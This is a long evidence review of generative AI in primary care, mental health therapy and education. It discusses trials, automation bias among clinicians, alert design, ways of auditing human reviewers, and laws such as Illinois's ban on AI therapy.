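*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who together saw 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

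After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which supplied 23% of the tool group's patients but only 9% of the others. Since the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the tool may have had no effect on failures. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

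Experts who read 2,000 records found that clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and also wrote better treatment plans.

The experts then examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

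In at least 439 of the 1,000 alerts, a clinician did not fully follow sound advice and the experts thought this was wrong. The published figures do not give the exact number, but of the 716 unjustified decisions, at most 195 can be cases in which the clinician followed the advice fully, and at most 82 can be cases in which the advice was neutral or worse. Some of those clinicians may have had reasons that the record did not show, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. Even so, the review failed far more often because clinicians neglected good advice than because they accepted bad advice.

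This makes the main result hard to interpret, because a tool whose alerts clinicians fully follow one time in five can do little for patients, however good its advice. In the PreA trial, Tao and colleagues found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This could mean that the doctors thought for themselves, or that they hardly used the chatbot's reports.

### When reviewers trust the machine too much

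Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls it an error of commission when a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission when the clinician does nothing because the AI raised no concern. Omission errors are harder to detect because there is no alert or draft to examine afterwards.

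*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures do not predict ordinary practice, because a hospital would not buy a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, but they do show that expertise protects only partly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more training helped.

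People defer to AI more when its answers are hard to check, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The paper also cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI. It adds that AI explanations do not reliably help and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more. A pharmacist will probably check an answer better with a link to the relevant line of the patient's record than with a fluent paragraph of reasoning.

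Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) trialled a more promising remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

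The trial does not show whether the general accuracy figure or the case-by-case warning made the difference. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, and the traffic light would then be green when it should be red. Still, the warnings are easy to produce and point reviewers to particular cases, so a hospital could reasonably test them on its own drafts.

### Too many alerts, or too few

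Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings when too many are trivial or wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics, tried to avoid it. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice from the first version of its AI tool. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct suggestions. The second version ran automatically, so Penda had to decide when it should interrupt.

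At first, Penda considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The team moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record. It also relaxed the rules on missing details of the patient's history, which had set off too many red alerts, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse. Another early fault was that acknowledging a red alert started a new check on unfinished notes, which could set off another red alert.

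Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, then compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with it. Even at the end of that study, 35% of visits with the tool initially produced a red alert. Alerts this frequent will not feel exceptional, which may help explain why clinicians in the later trial so often disregarded them.

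*Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024) describes a trial at a Chinese hospital's reception desk, where patients asked a talking chatbot for directions, help choosing a department and simple medical information. When software detected signs that the chatbot was unsure, such as "I cannot answer", it called a nurse to check or correct the reply. El Arab and colleagues report that the trial analysed 2,164 patients. Satisfaction averaged 3.91 out of 5 with the chatbot and nurse together and 3.39 with nurses alone. Patients had to repeat a question in 3.2% of cases with the chatbot and nurse, compared with 14.4% with nurses alone. Safety ratings were about the same.

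Nurses had to check few answers. The software flagged 34 of the 40 replies that were uncertain or potentially harmful, and the published accuracy figures imply only about two false alarms, for a total of roughly 36 alerts among 1,080 patients. But the other six risky replies reached patients unchecked. The confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 70% to 94%, so the system could miss up to 30% of such replies. The researchers rotated 20 nurses between the two arrangements every four hours, and their analysis does not appear to have accounted for differences between nurses or shifts. They did not measure nurses' total workload or what happened to patients later.

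A language model can also be wrong without sounding unsure. In one of the unsafe replies the researchers list, a chatbot answered a parent whose wheezing child had suddenly struggled to breathe. It gave directions to the paediatric department and only then mentioned the emergency department, whereas a nurse sent the family straight to emergency and told the staff there to expect them. The chatbot's reply contained none of the listed phrases that signal uncertainty. For dangers like this, a fixed rule should respond to the patient's words, as the heart-failure hospital's software already does with chest pain.

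### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on a tool every day may lose the ability to check it, though the evidence for this is weaker than the many warnings suggest. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that the warnings about trainees come partly from opinion pieces and surveys. In a small set of preliminary interviews reported in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (2026), most doctors did not fear losing their autonomy, although loss of skill emerged as a risk. The researchers in the Kenyan trial raise the same concern, but they followed patients for only 14 days and did not test clinicians without the tool.

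Some findings suggest that working with AI can build skill rather than erode it. Three of the five tutors interviewed after the LearnLM trial said that supervising the model had taught them better ways to question students. In Penda's earlier study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may also have learned what to type to avoid triggering the alert. Neither study measured how people performed without the AI, which is the only direct test of lost skill.

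Whether the clinician or the AI goes first probably matters. AI Consult comments on a decision the clinician has already begun to make, so she still practises making it. If a tool drafts the whole answer, she only approves or edits it, which is a different skill. The hospital could have the pharmacist answer one question in 20 without a draft, and check every three months whether those answers were getting worse or slower. It could then notice a loss of skill before the software stopped working.

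### Parents and carers as reviewers

Researchers have rarely studied relatives as checkers of AI output, but some evidence suggests where they could help. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey of British family doctors, 38% of the 141 who used AI note-taking software said it made more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. A carer who was present can tell whether the note attributes her words to her husband. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* mentions a test on messages to a clinic about patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other adult had written the message, GPT-4 recognised this only 76% of the time. The parent would notice if the reply was addressed to the wrong person.

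Carers can judge whether an account of life at home is accurate, whether the patient will understand a message, and whether "I'm fine" is a normal answer for them. Parents know when their child is tired or has already done the topic at school. Most carers and parents cannot judge whether a dose is safe, whether a symptom is harmless, or whether a hint will help a child learn.

Carers' corrections can also make the software less accurate. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, explain that stating a preferred diagnosis can steer a model's reasoning towards it. If a wife corrects a summary by adding "it's only his chest infection again", the software might therefore give a more reassuring and less accurate answer. A carer's screen could have one button for "this is not what happened" and another for "I am worried". The software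 would use her correction of the facts and send her worry to a nurse, but would not treat her explanation of the illness as a finding.

Checking five messages a day, at a minute each, takes a carer about 30 hours a year. That time is worth about $1,500 at the $50 an hour that the hospital pays carers in design sessions. A weekly summary that takes ten minutes to read would take less than nine hours a year, but it is too slow for anything urgent. A carer may also blame herself for a mistake she missed. The hospital should therefore make sure that the tool is safe even if she never opens a message, ask the patient what she may see, and let her stop at any time without losing access to the nurse.

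Students in the LearnLM trial had agreed that their tutors might use AI, but the screen did not show which sessions involved it. A parent checking a conversation would not know whether to question the tutor or the software.

### Setting up review and measuring it

The hospital can make these choices before launch and change them as results come in. Each choice needs its own measure, because a high approval rate can result from either good drafts or inattentive reviewers.

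| Choice | What the hospital does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees first | The pharmacist sees the question and the patient's medicines, chooses "yes", "no" or "phone the patient", and only then sees the draft | Errors caught and seconds spent, in weeks with this order and weeks with the draft first |
| Sampling | A nurse reads 60 randomly chosen follow-up questions a week, including some from each language group | Errors per 100 messages, by language and age |
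| Escalation | Fixed rules send urgent words to a nurse, and a second model marks doubtful drafts | Minutes until a nurse acts, share of alerts that needed action, and urgent messages in the random sample that raised no alert |
| Refusing an alert | The nurse taps a reason, such as "already done" or "I disagree" | Share of refusals that a second nurse, reading the same record, considers right |
| Seeded errors | The software adds known mistakes to the pharmacist's queue and blocks them from reaching patients | Share of planted mistakes caught |
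| Needless changes | A second pharmacist compares edited answers with the drafts, without knowing which is which | Share of edits that made a correct answer worse |

Showing the draft last should reduce automation bias because the pharmacist forms her own view before reading it. It also takes longer, so the hospital should do this only for answers that could cause serious harm. Nurses can check low-risk messages afterwards. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* (2026), patients with blood diseases talked to a language model alone, and nurses then read the conversations and filled the gaps. This saves patients from waiting, as long as no one acts on a dangerous answer before the nurse has read it.

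Seeded errors help keep a reviewer alert as well as measuring her work. Suppose the pharmacist approves 40 answers a day and 1% of the drafts are wrong. She would meet a real error about once every two and a half days, and less often with a better model. With one planted error a day, she would meet at least one error every working day. If she caught 14 of 20 planted errors over 20 days, her catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. If she caught 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%. Several pharmacists could pool their results to reach 100 planted errors within weeks.

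The planted errors should resemble real ones, so the hospital can take them from mistakes found in the weekly sample and from cases that patients and carers wrote in the design sessions. Staff should know in advance that the system includes them. The system should show the pharmacist each planted error on the day she misses it. Her manager should see only the department's total, or staff will start to look for planted errors instead of reading the answer.

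## Building therapy tools with therapists, carers and families

A therapist reviewing a chatbot's reply to a grieving man has nothing comparable to the patient records that a hospital pharmacist can use to check a drafted answer about ibuprofen. In therapy, the relationship between therapist and patient is part of the treatment, so a factually correct reply can still do harm if it leaves him feeling unheard.

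Most of the work in therapy happens when no therapist is present. Therapists set "homework", such as a mood diary, a breathing exercise or a note of what someone was thinking before a panic attack. Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, cite research showing that people who do more of this homework tend to improve more. In rehabilitation, relatives often lead the exercises between sessions. A child who sees a physiotherapist for one hour a week spends the rest of it mostly with her family, so her parents know whether a new exercise will fit between dinner and bedtime.

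### Who shaped the tools, and what they changed

Therapists receive clients' homework on paper, through apps and by word of mouth, and have little time to review it before a session. Wang and colleagues surveyed 27 licensed therapists about this, and met three therapists for an hour a week while designing a dashboard called TheraTrack. These three therapists brought worksheets and diary cards from their own practice, showed how they kept track of them, and sketched the screens they wanted. The survey and the sessions led to three requirements: help making sense of free-text entries, displays that therapists can adapt to each client's goals, and a single place for scattered records. In the finished tool, a language model summarises a client's journal, and each summary links to the entries it is based on.

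Fourteen therapists then tried TheraTrack. They reported less mental strain, and the links encouraged them to check summaries against the client's own words. The pilot did not measure whether clients got better. Only therapists took part in the survey, the design sessions and the pilot, although clients write the journals that the software reads. A client might write less frankly if she knew a program would summarise her journal, and her therapist cannot say for her whether she would.

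Patients had a larger part in designing a South Korean songwriting tool, but they joined late. For *Designing a Generative AI-Assisted Music Psychotherapy Tool for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (2026), Choi, Moon and colleagues interviewed six music therapists, who said that deaf clients, short of time and money, usually chose hearing training over emotional support. Four of the therapists then helped design a chatbot that guides a person in turning an experience into a song, while a second AI program composes the music. Because the therapists expected clients to be withdrawn and unsure of their songwriting, the chatbot suggests example answers and asks people to imagine the music as a picture or a scene.

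Twenty-three deaf people with cochlear implants tried the tool. They described emotional release and a new understanding of their experiences, and the questions about pictures were especially useful. These accounts don't show whether anyone was less depressed a month later. The testers were keen on music and used to communicating by text, so a deaf person who mainly signs might react differently. The researchers had left deaf people out of the first design phase because they wanted to begin with established therapy techniques, so deaf participants could react to a songwriting tool but had no chance to ask for something else.

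*Pathways to family-centered healthcare* (2025) describes an Italian workshop in which nine families of children with unilateral cerebral palsy, which affects movement on one side of the body, met online for 90 minutes. Four health professionals attended, mainly to listen. The organisers told a story about a family living with AI, and the families then mapped their own days on a shared screen and worked out where software might help. They wanted software that would adapt to their routines, improve contact with clinicians without replacing it, and give children more independence while parents kept oversight. They worried about privacy and the loss of empathy.

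The workshop shows that busy families will join a short online session, although these families had already volunteered for the wider research project. The workshop produced no tool, so the families' wishes have not yet been applied to a real decision, such as whether an app should tell a mother that her 13-year-old has skipped his exercises.

Speech and language therapy also depends on families, since parents often lead the daily practice. Developers need families to tell them, for example, when a pronunciation that a speech tool marks as wrong is normal in the child's dialect. In support for autistic people, people can disagree about the goal itself. Some programmes reward eye contact, and many autistic adults object that this teaches people to hide discomfort. A team that asked only parents and therapists could build an effective tool for a goal its users reject, so autistic adults should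 help choose the goal before anyone designs the software.

The developers of Suzy, a recovery chatbot for people with addictions, first interviewed 12 health professionals and eight patients, then built a scripted version that helped with cravings, appointments and goals. In June 2022, eight patients tried 12 tasks with it and gave it an average usability score of 93, against a benchmark of 68. The developers later replaced the script with a language model, which they shaped with addiction specialists and peer recovery coaches, who have been through addiction themselves.

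No patients tested the new version, according to *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, so the score of 93 applies only to the earlier, scripted chatbot, which could give only the answers that somebody wrote for it. The new version uses a language model, which may improvise when someone asks about hiding drugs or about a dose of buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The team therefore added stricter safety rules and emergency reporting. It has not measured either version's effect on drug use.

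The dementia project HAAL involved far more people, but patients and relatives took part only early on. *Making Co-Design More Responsible* (Lukkien, 2024) describes how partners in the Netherlands, Italy, Taiwan and Denmark designed a dashboard for paid dementia care staff. It combines data on sleep, eating, movement, mood and medication. The first round of focus groups included 146 people, among them people with dementia and their relatives. Later, 48 people ranked the devices that would supply the data, 21 sketched screens and 33 tested a clickable mock-up. The participants in those later rounds were care staff, managers and technical specialists, so the people whose data the devices would record were not involved in deciding what the screens would show.

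Participants in the design sessions raised privacy, accuracy, information overload and the need for staff to stay in control without being prompted. In a separate exercise, project members imagined two dashboards, one that displayed data and one that learned and recommended actions, and listed what might go wrong with each. Lukkien compared the results and found that the design sessions had been less specific about risks and about how those risks depend on one another and on the setting. The sessions had concentrated on what the dashboard could do for staff. A design team can easily correct this by devoting one session to possible harms and inviting relatives back for it.

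Carers may need therapy as well as deliver it. For *Co-Design to Meta-Design in Oncology Caregiving*, by Agwaonye, Peters and colleagues, 12 relatives or other informal carers and six paid carers of cancer patients in Nigeria tried an existing mental health app and proposed a better one. They wanted it to track their sleep, remind them to eat, and tell them when to seek professional help. One participant also wanted to see blood pressure and blood sugar, which would make the support app closer to a medical monitor. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes, too short to work through what such readings would mean for someone with no doctor to show them to.

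None of these projects compared patients who had the tool with patients who did not. The evidence on symptoms comes from a largely separate group of products, therapy chatbots built by companies and university laboratories.

### Chatbots with a therapist nearby

A therapy chatbot can run while clinicians watch, between sessions with a therapist, or by itself. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, found continuing human oversight in only a few studies. In one, therapists watched AI characters in a simulated scene that patients found frightening, and could make the scene milder or stop it. Most other studies reported no monitoring while patients used the chatbot.

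In the best-known trial, of Dartmouth's Therabot, clinicians supervised every reply. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports on 106 people with depression, an anxiety disorder or an eating disorder. Those with depression reported that their symptoms fell by 51% on average, and participants said they could trust Therabot about as much as a professional. The 51% figure measures change within one group, which includes people who would have recovered anyway, so it overstates the chatbot's effect.

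*What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a software vendor's blog post, adds that staff had to step in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and correct the chatbot 13 times, so the trial tested Therabot together with its supervisors. At the same rate, 10,000 users would need about 1,400 interventions over suicidal thoughts in eight weeks, although some of the 15 may have involved the same person. A clinic could staff that work, but nobody would do it if an app company sold Therabot without supervisors.

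Safety alerts do not always take up much staff time. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and did not need to contact anyone. These participants were probably less ill than Therabot's, so a clinic should estimate its workload from a pilot with its own patients.

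Many therapists prefer a chatbot that supports treatment between sessions. Psychotherapists interviewed for *How professional logics shape AI implementation in mental healthcare* thought it could remind patients of what they had covered in therapy, encourage them to practise and help them reflect. The therapists doubted it could handle emotionally complex situations without a therapist's understanding of the case.

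The evidence for this arrangement is promising but weak. Silicon Canals' *First Real-World Multisite Study*, a company press release, compares 150 patients in group therapy in England's National Health Service (NHS) who used an app called Limbic Care between sessions with 94 who had ordinary written exercises. It says the app users did better, but patients were not randomly assigned, and those who took up the app may have been more motivated. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot that added a chatbot to group therapy for students and let therapists read the exchanges. Nobody reported feeling worse, and the software raised no alerts. The students had only mild symptoms, so the pilot could hardly test whether the safeguards would work in a crisis.

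### Stand-alone chatbots

The strongest results for a chatbot without a therapist come from Israel. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy, or a waiting list. The Kai group finished about two points lower than either of the others on a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Their depression also fell compared with the waiting list, while symptoms of post-traumatic stress changed by similar amounts in all three groups.

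Average anxiety fell from 7.22 to 6.31 in the Kai group and rose from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list, so more than half of the two-point difference came from people without the chatbot getting worse. The trial ran from April to October 2025, a period that included Israel's war with Iran, which may explain the rise. Preventing a rise in anxiety is still a benefit. But anxiety rose just as much in the therapy groups as on the waiting list, so outperforming this group therapy is weak evidence of how Kai would compare with effective treatment by a person.

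Kai also has human oversight, with software that flags signs of acute distress for licensed clinicians to review. ConsultantLive (2026) identifies Shoshani as the company's chief psychologist, which is a reason to repeat the trial independently.

The loneliest students wrote to Kai about twice as much each week as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more. This supports offering a chatbot to people who have few others to talk to. However, the trial did not establish whether heavy use makes them more or less likely to seek out other people a year later, which is one of therapists' main concerns.

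A stand-alone chatbot's advantage can disappear when it is tested against a stronger comparison. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression either the chatbot Limbic Care or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both taught the same course in CBT, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. People with the app opened it 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it as people with the workbook did, but their symptoms improved no more.

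The researchers, most of whom work for Limbic, report that people who chose the app's guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety. Because these people selected themselves, they may have been keener to get better. For a health service, the main finding means that a well-made workbook is a respectable alternative when a chatbot is too risky or too expensive.

Ratings of therapeutic skill do not settle the question either, because a session can score well without relieving the patient's symptoms. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), also from Limbic, reports that the company's AI agents scored above licensed therapists on a scale for judging CBT sessions. Those agents may be better than the 2024 version of the app, which only matched a workbook. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct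 basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that found chatbots strong on empathy but poor at adapting techniques to the individual.

Several other trials found no clear benefit:

- Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports on women during pregnancy and after birth. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, describes what is probably the same trial and says that it covered a full year.
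- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no chatbot among 185 adults. The therapy chatbot group did slightly better, but the differences could be chance.
- In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, neither AI nor trained peers did better than no treatment in the main analysis. Among people who finished the course, the peers' clients did.
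- *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* offered an app called Wysa to patients waiting for NHS therapy. Depression improved by almost the same amount with and without it.

The Wysa trial is the closest to ordinary practice. The researchers invited 625 patients, of whom 99 agreed to take part and 76 entered the trial. Thirty of those dropped out, and with 46 people left, the trial could have missed a benefit of half a standard deviation. But even if the chatbot helps, a service cannot count on it to clear a waiting list when only about one patient in six accepts the invitation.

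*Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports a trial that divided 60 Afghan women into three groups. One used GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma, one used GPT-4 without those instructions, and one was put on a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly only in the group whose chatbot had the instructions. Instructions are the part of a chatbot that patients and therapists can most easily shape. Groups of about 20 are too small to give a reliable estimate of the benefit, so a larger trial should repeat the comparison, ideally with instructions that Afghan women have helped to write.

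*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies of depression and found an improvement of 0.40 SD (interval 0.17 to 0.62). Eight studies of anxiety showed essentially no improvement. Kai's largest symptom benefit was for anxiety, so results must depend a good deal on the type of chatbot, the users or the comparison group. Many trials are also short. In another review, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, the average chatbot programme lasted under four weeks, which is too short to see whether people relapse.

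### Dropout and harm

At the three-month follow-up, 36% of the students in the Kai trial did not complete the questionnaires. Losses were similar in all three groups, which makes bias less likely, but the comparison could still be biased if students left the waiting list and the chatbot for different reasons, as they may have. The share of the Kai group still using the chatbot regularly fell from 83% in week four to 61% in week 12.

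Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* reports no serious adverse effects from Kai. In a separate trial, Limbic Care users had no more adverse events than workbook users. But Kai's trial excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and Limbic Care's excluded anyone who reported a risk of self-harm. The results therefore support offering these chatbots to people with mild or moderate symptoms, but not to patients in crisis.

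Trials of a few hundred people will also miss rare harms. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the harms of mental health chatbots. The review listed 22 types of harm, including problems caused by bias and flattery, but could not establish how often they occur. A provider with thousands of chatbot users should therefore collect reports of harm and publish how many it receives alongside its number of users.

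### What therapists want, and people who have no therapist

*Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of mental health clinicians. Clinicians most readily accepted AI for notes, session summaries and reports, which would leave them more time for patients. Many were also open to tools that spot patterns or suggest who needs help first, as long as a clinician decides. They were most wary of AI that diagnoses, responds to crises or conducts therapy.

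These clinicians' fears included breaches of confidentiality, unsafe advice, patients trusting a fluent machine too much, and confusion over who is responsible for mistakes. Some also feared that employers would use AI as a cheaper substitute for their work. This concern reflects a professional interest, but patients could reasonably share it if a service cuts therapists before showing that the replacement works. Many of the clinicians had little experience of clinical AI, so their opinions are better evidence of what would make them refuse a tool than of how well it would perform.

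Hudson and colleagues found that clinicians wanted training, clear rules on responsibility and, in some studies, a role in introducing the tools. They recommend starting with low-risk tools for clinicians. A clinic that follows this advice would try something like TheraTrack before a chatbot for patients.

As in eye screening, many people cannot get professional care. Dartmouth estimates that the US has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The Suzy team notes that only 6% of Americans aged 12 or over with a substance use disorder received treatment in 2021.

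That argument is strong for people with mild symptoms, for whom a chatbot or a workbook is clearly worth offering, but it weakens as the illness gets more severe. The trials largely excluded the people with the greatest need and nobody to turn to, and these people have no therapist to notice if they get worse. A service could offer them a chatbot while it finds them a therapist, provided that clinicians read the alerts day and night. EurekAlert! reports that Kai's operators already have a human support team available at all times.

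### What the law allows

In August 2025, Illinois adopted one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only a licensed professional may provide therapy. The professional may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also help with scheduling, billing and records, but the client must consent in writing before software records or transcribes a session. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy are exempt.

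Nevada also acted in 2025, barring companies from offering AI built to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Licensed professionals there may still use AI for administrative work. Utah took a lighter approach that year, allowing mental health chatbots but requiring them to disclose that they are AI, and restricting advertising and the sale of users' data. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) counts 78 further bills on mental health chatbots in 27 states in 2026. A team should check the current law in every state where its users live before launch and each year afterwards.

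On a plain reading, the Illinois Act would treat the tools in this section as follows, though a lawyer should confirm each case.

| Tool | What the AI does | Likely position in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| TheraTrack | Summarises homework for the therapist | Mostly allowed, but a summary that labels a client's mood might count as detecting emotions |
| Limbic Care between group sessions | Leads CBT exercises in conversation | Probably barred, because it holds therapeutic conversations with clients |
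| Therabot with clinicians supervising | Conducts therapy by text | Barred, despite the supervision |
| A digital CBT workbook | Nothing, since the text is fixed | Allowed as self-help if it does not claim to be therapy |
| A general chatbot that does not claim to offer therapy | Answers whatever the user asks | Probably outside the ban |

The law does not exempt tools designed with patients and therapists, because it regulates who acts when the tool runs. The last row shows a weakness in this approach, since someone in Illinois can still discuss suicidal thoughts with a general chatbot at night but cannot use a purpose-built one that alerts a clinician. The ban does protect people from companies that sell untested software as therapy, a serious risk while nobody knows how common the harms are.

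A rule that made a licensed clinician responsible for each service, including its response to crises, would fit the trial evidence better than a ban on chatbots talking to clients. It would let Illinois residents use a supervised chatbot while stopping companies from selling one without a responsible clinician. It would also be harder to enforce, because checking whether anyone reads a chatbot's alerts at night is harder than checking whether it talks to clients.

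## Building learning tools with teachers and families

The 19-university trial tested AI that instructors had designed themselves. It is the strongest evidence so far that AI designed by teachers can help students learn, but it does not show that the instructors' involvement in the design caused the gain.

### What the instructors built

Li and colleagues worked with 42 instructors and 7,200 students in 55 classes (each one instructor teaching one course), mostly in statistics, data analysis and other applied quantitative subjects. Each instructor had taught the course before but had not yet built AI into it, and wrote a proposal for doing so before learning whether the class would start at once or a term later. The proposal had to go beyond what students already did for themselves, so a homework assistant that drew on the course materials qualified, but simply letting students use ChatGPT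 on homework did not.

Instructors in both groups got the same help, including online meetings every two months, two workshops, sample instructions for chatbots, and a platform for setting up AI agents. The researchers later catalogued the tools in 30 classes. On average, each class used AI for three of the purposes below.

| Purpose | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the course | 25 | An assistant that explains concepts and knows the deadlines |
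| Coaching by asking questions | 19 | A programming partner that explains errors but does not write graded code |
| Practice and revision | 18 | A generator that puts exam topics into new real-world settings |
| Role-play | 8 | A factory owner whose business problem students turn into a mathematical model |
| Simulations and games | 8 | A negotiation in which students' own AI agents bargain with another AI |
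| Reflection | 6 | A career mentor that connects the course to a student's résumé |
| Learning to check AI | 5 | A hunt for errors in an AI's work |

Some choices depended on knowledge that a central developer would not have. One instructor worried that a chatbot would use different terms and symbols from the course, and set rules to prevent it. Another had students talk to an AI playing a business owner who only partly explained a problem, so that they had to work out what to ask.

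### Higher exam scores

The researchers measured how much each class's scores had changed from earlier years, then compared the change in classes that had the AI with the change in classes still waiting for it. This was meant to cancel out any trend affecting every class. They counted only supervised, in-person exams, because a student can do well on an unsupervised test by asking a chatbot.

The gain of 0.32 SD comes from analysing individual students' results. Using class averages instead gives a gain of 0.26 SD (interval 0.02 to 0.51), and the lower end of that interval is close to zero. The class averages include students who did not want to share their individual records, so they are less open to bias from who agreed to take part.

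Engagement and satisfaction did not detectably change. The estimates were slightly negative, at −0.07 SD for engagement (−0.35 to 0.20) and −0.11 SD for satisfaction (−0.31 to 0.10), so the data are as compatible with a modest fall as with no change. The engagement estimate combines different measures, such as attendance, homework completion and visits to the course website, which makes a real change harder to detect.

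Students who answered an anonymous survey were much more positive. For every student who said the AI had made the course worse, about 16 said it had improved it. But only 2,019 of 4,898 replied, and keen users were probably more likely to reply. In interviews, 13 of the 25 instructors who had introduced their tools described uneven use. One found that students ignored the AI "unless you give bonus points" or make it part of a class requirement. Six noticed students asking people for help less often, for instance sending fewer emails or coming to fewer office hours.

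The learning result also covers only 44 of the trial's 67 class-terms (one class in one term), with 4,768 students. The researchers dropped ten class-terms because students could have used AI in the exam. This rule is sensible for measuring learning, but they had not planned it in advance. They also left out two classes in the AI group that barely used their tools. The instructor of one had found the AI's answers too inaccurate and had no time to improve them. Leaving out failures like this can make an approach look better than it is, but an analysis that included both classes gave similar results.

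Another reason for caution is that 39 of the paper's authors designed tools tested in the trial. An instructor who spent weeks building a practice tool might unintentionally set an exam closer to what the tool teaches. The researchers reduced this risk by making instructors choose their measures before random assignment and by excluding classes whose assessments changed substantially. Independent examiners would have reduced it further. All the instructors were also volunteers with unusually good technical support, so a university that simply tells its staff to build chatbots should expect smaller benefits.

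### What a delayed start cannot show

The trial compared classes that had their instructor's tool with classes that were waiting a term for it, whose students could still use ordinary chatbots by themselves. It shows that having the tools was better than waiting for them. Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own classes, and contrast their tools with those that universities or researchers impose, but no class in the trial used a centrally designed tool.

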